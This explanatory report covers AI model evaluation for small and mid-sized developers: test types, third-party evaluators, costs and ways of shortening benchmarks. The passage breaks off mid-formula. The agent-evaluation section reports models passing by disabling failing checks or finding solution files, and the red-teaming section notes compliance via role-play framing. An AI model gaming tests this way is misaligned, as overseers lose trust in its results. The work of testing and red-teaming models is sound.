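# AI model evaluation for small and mid-sized developers: costs, access and shared testing criteria

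## What does it mean to evaluate an AI model, and who does it?

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. Developers need these tests because they cannot work out a model's abilities from its design. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a large language model learns many tasks just from training to predict the next word of internet text, and that researchers cannot easily tell in advance which tasks it will learn. People use evaluation results to choose a model for a job, follow the field's progress, and manage risk.

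Testing an advanced model well takes computing power, specialists and time. A small company has less of each than a frontier developer, which trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Common testing criteria are often proposed as a remedy, as are tests that one organisation runs and many others rely on.

The field does not use the word "evaluation" consistently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses it for a single set of tasks. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, notes that others call such a set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The second usage is clearer, because a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, is only one form of evaluation.

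### Small and mid-sized developers

A small or mid-sized developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies AI models without a frontier developer's money or staff, though laws set their own size limits. Some train models from scratch, which means they choose the data and the design and pay for the whole training run. Others adapt a model released by another company through further training, known as post-training or fine-tuning.

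Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with 30 people by VentureBeat's count, began by adapting existing models and then spent 65% to 70% of its capital on building its own, according to Dina (2026) in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. Its entire 2025 line-up of models cost about $20 million, including salaries. The largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

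In practice, the two types overlap. Trinity Large's post-training data included instructions generated by stronger "teacher" models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its model Inkling, according to Axios's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Adapting a model also differs from merely using one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, either through further training or by adding major features such as tool use. A company that only builds someone else's model into a product falls outside this definition.

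The distinction matters for testing because a company that trains a model from scratch has no earlier results, while one that adapts a model starts with whatever results the original developer published. Those results may no longer hold, since further training can change a model's skills and its safeguards.

A small company can release a strong model. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues treat any general-purpose model within a year of the state of the art as frontier AI. By that standard, a company with 30 employees could release a frontier model.

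### Four tests before a release

Such a company might train a general-purpose language model and plan to publish the weights (another word for the parameters), so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Once it publishes them, it cannot take the release back.

The company would probably start with a **question-and-answer benchmark**. The inputs are a list of questions, the wording of the prompt around them, and settings such as how much the model may reason before it answers. A program marks multiple-choice answers, and a second language model often marks open-ended ones against a written rubric. The international network advises evaluators to check a sample of the second model's marks against human ones. The result is a percentage, preferably with a margin of error.

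The percentage describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Arcee measured 43.94% for Trinity Large before post-training, with five worked examples in the prompt, and 63.32% for the post-trained preview version. Evaluators can also inflate a score by rewording the prompt until the model does better, because this fits the prompt to those particular questions. The network therefore recommends tuning on one part of the benchmark, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and reporting the score only on items not used for tuning.

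More people read benchmark scores than any other test result. Developers use them to guide training, the public uses them to rank models, and customers use them to draw up a shortlist. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. NIST also considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, a description that fits a 30-person company well. The evaluation chapter of Arcee's technical report, for example, covers capability benchmarks and running speed but not safety, though Arcee may have run safety tests that the chapter doesn't mention.

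A high score can also be misleading. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* points out that developers sometimes optimise a model for the test at the expense of other goals, and that a model whose training data included the questions will score higher than its abilities justify.

In an **agent evaluation**, the model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. The company supplies a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code without affecting anything outside. The evaluation produces a success rate and a transcript of every attempt.

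Evaluators need to read the transcripts because models sometimes pass by taking a shortcut. The network's examples include looking up the answers online, disabling the checks that would have failed, and finding solution files left in the test environment. When Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it gave a zero to every attempt that the model had contaminated with a solution from the web. Inkling scored 63.8%, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the document that describes the model to its users. A customer who wants a coding assistant will care more about this score than about a score on science questions, but it predicts the customer's own experience only as far as the customer's scaffold resembles the one used in the test. The transcripts also show the developer how the model behaves when nobody is directing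 each step.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards, the technical measures a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of it. They enter harmful requests, some plain and some disguised as role-play or spread over a long conversation. They should also enter harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model can look safe just by refusing many requests. The test produces two rates, how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and a list of the attacks that worked.

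Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial requests in the FORTRESS benchmark and 95.9% on the benign ones, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1%. Claude Fable 5's scores fit what one would expect from a model that refuses more requests of both kinds. Which model's pattern is better depends on who will use the model.

The list of attacks is mainly for the developer, which can fix the weaknesses before release. Publishing the full list would help attackers, so customers and the public usually see a summary. For example, Thinking Machines Lab disclosed that Inkling sometimes complied with prompts on harmful topics that used role-play or indirect framing, and advised customers to add their own filters. Results from human red-teamers are hard to compare between models because, as CSET notes, they vary with the testers' expertise and even their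 mood.

A **dangerous-capability test** measures what a model could do without its refusals, which users can train away once the weights are public. The imagined company takes a version of its model with refusals suppressed, or one it has deliberately trained for harmful tasks, and tests its knowledge and practical skill in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A raw score is little indication of danger, so the company compares the result with a baseline, which may be other public models, human experts, or what people can already find with a search engine.

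In an uplift study, some testers attempt a task with the model and others without it. Differences among the testers can obscure the model's effect. In a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks, which CSET cites, participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. The study tested much weaker models than today's, but uplift is still difficult to measure with human participants.

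Small companies are the least able to run this test. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. The developer needs the result to decide whether to release the model, and a regulator will be more interested in it than in any of the company's benchmark scores.

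### Who runs the tests

The company can run all four. It knows the model best and has access to every version, including those it will never publish. But it also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who assess themselves as "checking their own homework", and they point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A company of 30 people may not have a separate safety team.

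Customers test for a narrower purpose: to find out whether the model works in their product, in their language and with their users. One employer screening job applications might care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones, so a model that suits the first could fail the second. Thinking Machines Lab tells Inkling's users to run their own evaluation of performance, safety and fairness before deploying the model. Customers of an open-weight model can test it thoroughly because they have the weights, but few will have the skills to look for dangerous capabilities.

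A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not build and does not sell. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how four of them tested the Inkling model before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about self-harm. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. This division of labour suggests that evaluation has become specialised work.

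The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three jobs that outside assessors do. They may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or provide expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. A small company will often need the third most, but this help gives customers less independent evidence than a new test with different methods.

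Third-party evaluators can also differ in how independent they are. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and requires its approval before they publish. The compensation never depends on the result. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding third-party evaluation, amid questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

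The organization that runs a test may not have written it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four sources of new evaluations: government bodies, governments working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and AI companies. When an independent laboratory runs a developer's own test, the results still miss whatever the test fails to cover.

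### Scores, judgements and certificates

Evaluation scores, such as Inkling's 78.0% on adversarial requests, do not by themselves determine whether a model should be released. Thinking Machines Lab based its decision to release Inkling on a judgement that publishing the weights would probably not make the world noticeably more dangerous than existing open models already had. Another developer with the same scores could honestly decide differently, for example by applying an absolute limit on harm, which would be harder to meet than a comparison with existing models.

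The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar gap in the procedures of large developers. These developers first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add protections and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision depends on how people will use the model and on the wider risk landscape. A developer can reason badly at this step even when every measurement is sound, for example by treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

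A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or an organisation meets a stated standard. The closest equivalent in AI is the audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, in which qualified outsiders with access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. Certification requires a standard, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities do not yet exist, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that it is premature to talk of auditing companies' safety claims, because companies do not state them in a structured form that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of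 AI.

Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with an explicit statement of when it is valid. With open weights, the file that the imagined company publishes stays the same, so a result for that exact file remains valid, but it may not hold for the altered copies that other people will make.

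### Shared criteria, shared results and a shared evaluator

Suppose the company wants to sell its services to a bank and a hospital, and each asks for evidence that the model is safe. If the two customers agree on what to test, how to test it and how to report the results, and then each run the test, they have shared criteria. If the hospital instead accepts the results of a test that the bank has already paid for, the customers share results, and the company avoids a second round of testing. If both customers insist on the same testing organisation, they have a shared evaluator.

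Each arrangement can exist without the others. The international network's guidance offers common practice to evaluators in many countries, but it doesn't require them to accept one another's findings, and it doesn't appoint a single body to do the testing. Brundage and colleagues hope that businesses and government agencies will rely on shared independent assessments instead of their own, and they want many competing auditors to supply them. NIST has begun a programme that tests outside developers' models on data those developers have never seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST is the only body doing the measuring in that programme, but customers can ignore its scores or commission others.

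Debates about testing often confuse the three, and people then apply an argument about one to another. Shared criteria do not by themselves spare the imagined company any tests, because every customer may still demand a new one. The fear that one laboratory's mistake would spread to everyone who trusts it is a reason to want several evaluators, but they can all use the same criteria.

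## What does it cost to run the tests?

Running an agent benchmark once on one model usually costs between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars, though the most demanding benchmarks cost nearly $10,000. A company that has spent $50 million on training can easily afford that. But a single run often gives an unreliable score, and developers test many versions of a model before they release one, so a small developer can end up spending a large share of its budget on testing.

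### How the bill adds up

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. The cost of running a benchmark once is:

> tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + computing environments

The developer pays this amount again whenever it repeats the run or tests a new version of the model.

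A benchmark's designers usually fix the number of tasks, and the evaluator chooses how many times a model attempts each one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the performance and price of models, tests them on nine benchmarks, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. For example, each model gets one attempt at each of 3,000 factual questions, three at each of 132 coding tasks, and five at each of 40 physics problems. Across all nine benchmarks, a model makes 6,252 attempts at 5,156 tasks.

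The number of tokens per attempt varies much more. A model answering a factual question reads and writes a few lines. An agent works in steps, and at each step it normally rereads the full record of its work so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the agent has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

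Some providers charge less for input that the model has recently processed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on repeated input, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

OpenAI built the MLE-bench benchmark from 75 competitions on the data-science website Kaggle. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports giving each agent 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per competition. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass through the benchmark. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the input would cost $1,275 and the output $750. If nine tenths of the input qualified for the discount, the input cost would fall to less than $300.

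The 1,800 hours of GPU time would cost another $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. That rate comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The survey estimates that one run of MLE-bench costs about $5,500 at o1-preview's older prices. Grading adds almost nothing to the cost because a program does it.

Grading costs more when a program can't check the answer. In PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an agent based on OpenAI's o1 cost $400 per paper in usage fees, and that grading cost $66 per paper. For 20 papers, that comes to $9,320 before GPU time. The Hugging Face survey puts the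 full cost at about $9,500.

The cost of grading depends heavily on which model is the judge. Starace and colleagues compared several models' grades with those of human experts, using the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. They chose o3-mini, which scored 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, so grading with it would have cost about twice as much as running the agent. GPT-4o mini cost $8 but scored 0.59. Human grading took tens of hours per paper.

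### What particular benchmarks cost

In 2022 most benchmarks were still lists of questions, and some were already expensive. Stanford University's HELM benchmark tested 30 language models on 42 sets of tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that usage fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, while open models that the researchers ran themselves needed 540 to 4,200 GPU hours each. The total was roughly $100,000.

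Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, then made even question-and-answer tests more expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article about models from 2024 and early 2025, reports that Artificial Analysis spent $109 testing GPT-4o on seven benchmarks and $2,767 testing o1 on the same seven. The reasoning model produced about eight times as many tokens, and each token cost about three times as much, so the bill was 25 times as high.

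The best-known public figures on the cost of testing agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at the tasks in nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. Running ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while running Online Mind2Web, in which agents use live websites, cost over $450. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

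*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent costs, collected in June 2026, for testing three frontier models with the same scaffold. The table below combines these figures with those for the larger research benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 54 software tasks | $64 to $674 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
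| GAIA | 165 questions that require research | $122 to $1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software problems | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research problems | $140 to $840, GPU time only | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
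| PaperBench | 20 papers to reproduce | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

Which model was cheapest to test depended on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth as much as Claude 5 on Commit0, but it was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified. A developer therefore can't estimate the cost of one benchmark very well from the cost of another.

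By autumn 2026 the cost differences between models were even larger. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index of nine benchmarks in October, two of the ten highest-scoring models were GPT-6.1 Terra, which cost $0.96 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $13.04. These figures are weighted averages, according to *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, so multiplying them by the number of tasks would not give the total bill.

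Tests in simulated environments cost a similar amount. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for robotics, cites an experiment by Espinola and colleagues that tested six frontier models at three levels of reasoning effort. The experiment's 1,800 attempts at robot tasks cost $4,936 in total.

Testing new models can stay expensive even as the cost of a given level of AI performance falls. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. In the robotics review, for example, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 91% of the time on one set of simulated tasks at $60 per task, while the later Opus 5.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time at $18. But developers mostly want to test new models on tasks that are still difficult, and these models often cost more per token and work for longer. GPT-6 Astra's token prices, for instance,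 are 2.5 times those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How settings and scaffolds change the price

The cost of testing a model can vary widely with its effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04 per task. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a developer could often save money by testing at lower effort without losing much accuracy. But testing Opus 5.5 only at its lowest setting would badly understate what it can do.

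Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limit, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A low score under a tight limit may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Mistaking that for a lack of ability is a serious error in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may be willing to spend more than the evaluator did.

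Avoiding the error is expensive. On TerminalBench, the institute's researchers allowed up to 10 million tokens for each of five attempts at each of 86 tasks. A model that used its full allowance would consume 4.3 billion tokens, compared with about 2.5 billion for the entire HAL leaderboard. At GPT-6 Astra's input prices, 4.3 billion tokens would cost $43,000, or $4,300 if all of them qualified for the discount on repeated text. The actual cost would be lower because many attempts end early.

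Scaffolds also affect the price, but some of the most quoted figures exaggerate their effect. The Hugging Face survey describes a $22,000 series of experiments with Exgentic, a framework for testing agents, in which the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The survey treats this as evidence of how much the scaffold matters. But *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, the post that launched Exgentic's public rankings, explains that each configuration pairs a scaffold with a model, so some of the difference must come from the models.

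Four of the leaderboard's top five entries use Claude Opus 4.5, which allows a fairer comparison. Their cost per task ranged from $3.78 to $8.54, depending on the scaffold. The most expensive entry also had the highest success rate, at 73%, compared with 62% for the cheapest. In this small sample, the choice of scaffold roughly doubled the cost, and some of the extra money bought better performance.

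A comparison from HAL has the same flaw. On Online Mind2Web, an agent using GPT-5 cost $171 and another using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because the agents used different models, the scaffold can't account for the whole difference in cost.

### Why reliable results cost several times as much

Most of the prices above cover a single run. Agents don't behave the same way each time, and a small difference in an early step can change the outcome. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks and found that in 42% of configurations, rerunning the agent changed whether it finished at all. In that study, it took about five runs to compare configurations reliably.

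Differences between competing systems can easily be smaller than this noise. In one experiment in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the average scores of six pairings of agent and model fell within a range of 0.0095, while repeated runs of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. A developer who ran each pairing once and chose the one with the highest score would mostly have been choosing at random.

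Repeating a test reduces noise slowly, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.87 and 4 percentage points for the same agent on the same coding tasks. At the high end of that range, if a developer runs an old and a new version once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which would hide most real improvements. With eight runs of each, it falls to 2 points. The paper puts the cost of running all its experiments three times at about $7,500, and only some of them were repeated.

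The number of runs a developer needs depends on what it wants to learn. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one open-weight model five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and gave inconsistent results on the other 16. A few runs could be enough here for a developer who only wants an overall score, but finding out whether the model can be trusted with a particular task takes many more.

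A stricter measure counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every attempt. The Hugging Face survey cites a customer-service benchmark where an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task and the attempts were independent, it would pass only about 2% of tasks eight times in a row. The actual score was much higher, so the agent was probably dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't show.

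Running every test eight times would raise the cost of the HAL leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

### Paying again for each version

Developers also test their models long before release. They change the training data, the prompt or the scaffold, then rerun the benchmark to see whether it helped. Shi and colleagues write that one development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs. At $715 a run, testing 30 versions on SWE-bench Verified would cost more than $21,000, even if each version were tested only once.

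Developers who train from scratch also save and test intermediate versions, called checkpoints, to see how training is going. The Pythia project, which the research group EleutherAI created to study training, released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all. The Hugging Face survey cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than the training itself. This is most likely with small models, which are cheap to train.

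A benchmark score means little to customers unless they can see how other models did under the same conditions, so a careful developer also pays to test its competitors' models. Some teams avoid this expense by copying published scores. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) compared its machine-learning agent with results that others had reported on MLE-bench, because running the complete benchmark was too expensive. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on every team having used similar hardware and settings.

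### Evaluation costs compared with development budgets

HAL's $40,000 is about $4,400 for each of its nine models, or about $36,000 per model if the tests are run eight times. The table compares these sums with two budgets: a $50 million training run, at the low end of the Hugging Face survey's range for frontier models, and a hypothetical $500,000 project to adapt an existing model. It also shows the cost of testing ten candidate versions.

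| Amount of testing | Cost | Share of $50 million | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one run | $4,400 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| One version, eight runs | $36,000 | 0.07% | 7% |
| Ten versions, one run each | $44,000 | 0.09% | 9% |
| Ten versions, eight runs each | $356,000 | 0.7% | 71% |

The larger developer can pay for the most thorough option with less than 1% of its training budget. The same option would cost the smaller developer more than everything else in the project. The smaller developer would probably test all ten versions once and repeat the tests only on the top scorer, which would cost about $76,000, or 15% of the budget. However, one noisy run could then eliminate the best version.

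Many small developers fall between these two cases. Arcee AI, which spent about $20 million on its 2025 models, could buy the most thorough option for less than 2% of that sum.

The $4,400 average is a rough guide at best, and it probably overstates the cost of testing a typical model once. The most expensive of the nine benchmarks cost about $450 per run on average, so a single pass through all nine would have averaged at most about $4,050. The $4,400 figure is higher because Kapoor and colleagues tested some models at two levels of reasoning effort and ran several benchmarks with two scaffolds. Expensive models also raise the average. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model in the study.

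*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more typical figure. Testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of about $800, based on a later and slightly larger set of HAL's records. At that price, eight runs of ten versions would cost $64,000, which is still a substantial 13% of the $500,000 project.

In other respects the average is too low. HAL's total excludes salaries and the $20,000 run that the researchers skipped, which would have raised the total by half. More importantly, the nine benchmarks cover only coding, web use, scientific work and customer service, so a developer that needs red-teaming or tests for dangerous capabilities will pay for them separately.

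For some specialised models, testing costs far more than training. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, is a benchmark for models that predict how physical systems behave. To evaluate a new design, researchers train it 80 times, with different data and settings. According to the Hugging Face survey, this takes about 960 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with 12 hours for training the model once.

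### Is the bill the same for a small developer?

Some testing costs are the same for small and large developers, but the largest cost, running the model, is usually much lower for small models. Running the same seven benchmarks cost $2,767 for o1 and $141 for the smaller o1-mini, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. A developer testing its own model also pays for computing time instead of the list price per token, and it may already own or rent the hardware.

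There are exceptions. A small company can have a large model, as Arcee does with Trinity Large. Weaker models may also waste money on tasks they can't do. In the experiments behind *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones.

Using a cheaper model reduces the usage fees for a test, but the grader and the computing environment cost the same whichever model is tested. If a small developer's model cost a tenth as much to run on PaperBench as the o1 agent did, the usage fees would fall from $8,000 to $800, but grading would still cost $1,320, more than 60% of the new total. On MLE-bench, the GPU time would cost $2,700 even if the model were free to run. A cheaper model saves the most on question-and-answer benchmarks that a program can mark. Longer tests can also be shortened.

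A small developer pays full list price to test other companies' models for comparison. A leading model at its highest effort setting may cost far more to test than the developer's own.

Setting up a test takes about as much work in a small company as in a large one. Kapoor and colleagues write that preparing a single benchmark could take someone a week before HAL's shared software existed. A large developer can reuse that work for many models, while a small one may use the benchmark only a few times. A small company may also lack engineers with the skills to do the work.

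Designing a new test costs much more than running one. Each of PaperBench's 20 rubrics took several weeks to write and check with one of the original paper's authors. Small developers can use public benchmarks like this one without paying for the design, but the questions may be in their models' training data. A developer that wants a private test has to pay someone to create it.

Security tests can require expensive information about software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Buying one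 would use 10% to 20% of the $500,000 for the adaptation project.

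## Can the tests be made cheaper without losing what they measure?

A developer can cut a question-and-answer benchmark to a hundredth of its length and still learn roughly where a model ranks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports possible savings of 100 to 200 times for such benchmarks, but only 2 to 3.5 times for agent evaluations and almost no savings for tests that involve training a model. These figures apply to methods that rank models in nearly the same order as the full test. A developer that needs an exact score, or evidence that a failure is rare, can save much less.

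### What a random sample shows

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to pick some of its questions at random. The score on the sample is an estimate of the score on the whole set, and the typical size of its error, called the standard error, is

> √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions in the sample. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If a model is right 70% of the time, 100 questions give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the margin of error is about ±9 points. With 14,000 questions, the length of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the margin is ±0.8 points. The test is 140 times as long, but only 12 times as precise.

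Developers often care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores. If each model gets its own 100 random questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is ±13 points. Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 7% of questions, and B is right and A wrong on 3%, so that A is 4 points better. With 100 shared questions, the margin is ±6 points, which is too wide to show that A is better. Narrowing it to ±4 points takes about 240 questions.

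If the number of attempts is fixed, trying new questions is usually better than repeating old ones. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied the HELM benchmark, which asked a model each question with three different sets of worked examples. Spreading the same number of attempts over more questions, with one set of examples each, made the average score more reliable. A developer still needs to repeat questions to find out whether a model is dependable on a particular task.

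### Cheap tests first

Perlitz and colleagues also designed Flash-HELM, a staged version of the benchmark. More people care whether a model ranks first or third than whether it ranks 27th or 30th, so Flash-HELM divides the ranking into five tiers (first place, 2nd to 4th, 5th to 9th, 10th to 19th, and everything below) and measures more precisely near the top.

A new model first answers a sample of 20 questions, which gives it a provisional rank. The program then calculates the best rank the model could plausibly hold, given the usual error for a sample of that size. If the error is six places, a model that comes 30th could be 24th at best, so it belongs in the bottom tier and testing stops. A model that comes 12th might be sixth, so it goes on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 questions and, if necessary, the full benchmark.

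Flash-HELM gave seven models not used in its design ranks close to those from the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less computation. The reduction is largest for weak models because their testing stops first, while models that might rank first have to be run on the whole test.

The same study found that HELM's main ranking, which combined 16 scenarios (types of task), barely changed when each scenario had fewer questions but changed a lot when whole scenarios were dropped. A short test should therefore include a few questions from every scenario.

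Even the full benchmark could not reliably order models that were adjacent in the ranking. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to order them with an average error rate below 5%.

Later work supports staged testing for clear cases. But in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that models of similar ability may need almost the full test. This limits the savings for a small developer, whose ten candidate versions of one model are probably closer to each other in ability than HELM's 37 models were. Staged tests can also take longer, because each stage has to wait for the one before.

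Checking the results repeatedly also produces false winners. If a developer looks after every batch of questions and stops as soon as one version seems significantly better, it will be wrong more often than the 5% a standard test allows. Ling and colleagues describe stopping rules that correct for this.

### Choosing questions by item response theory

Many benchmark questions duplicate one another, so a well-chosen sample can do better than a random one. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) studied six language classification benchmarks and found many pairs of questions on which models' confidence in the right answer was strongly correlated. One question could therefore represent a group of correlated questions. Using between 1 and 30 of these representative questions, or "anchor points", ranked 87 model-prompt combinations more accurately than using random samples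 did.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, developed the idea with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. Their version assumes that

> pᵢₗ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- pᵢₗ is the probability that model l answers question i correctly.
- θₗ (theta) is a list of numbers for the model's abilities, which the method has to estimate.
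- αᵢ (alpha) is a list of the same length for how much the question depends on each ability.
- αᵢ·θₗ is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists.
- βᵢ (beta) is a number for the question's difficulty. The higher it is, the less likely a correct answer.
- exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

For example, if a question depends on a single ability, with α = 2 and β = 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 88% at an ability of 1.5 and 12% at −0.5.

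To build a short test, Maia Polo and colleagues collected public results for 395 models. They fitted this formula to the results from three quarters of the models to estimate α and β for every question, and kept the rest to check the method. A program then sorted MMLU's 14,000 questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β, and picked the question closest to the centre of each group. A new model answers only these 100 questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its question's group.

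The 100 answers also make it possible to estimate the new model's abilities, θ. The formula then gives the model's chance of success on each of the 13,900 questions it never saw, and so a second estimate of its full score:

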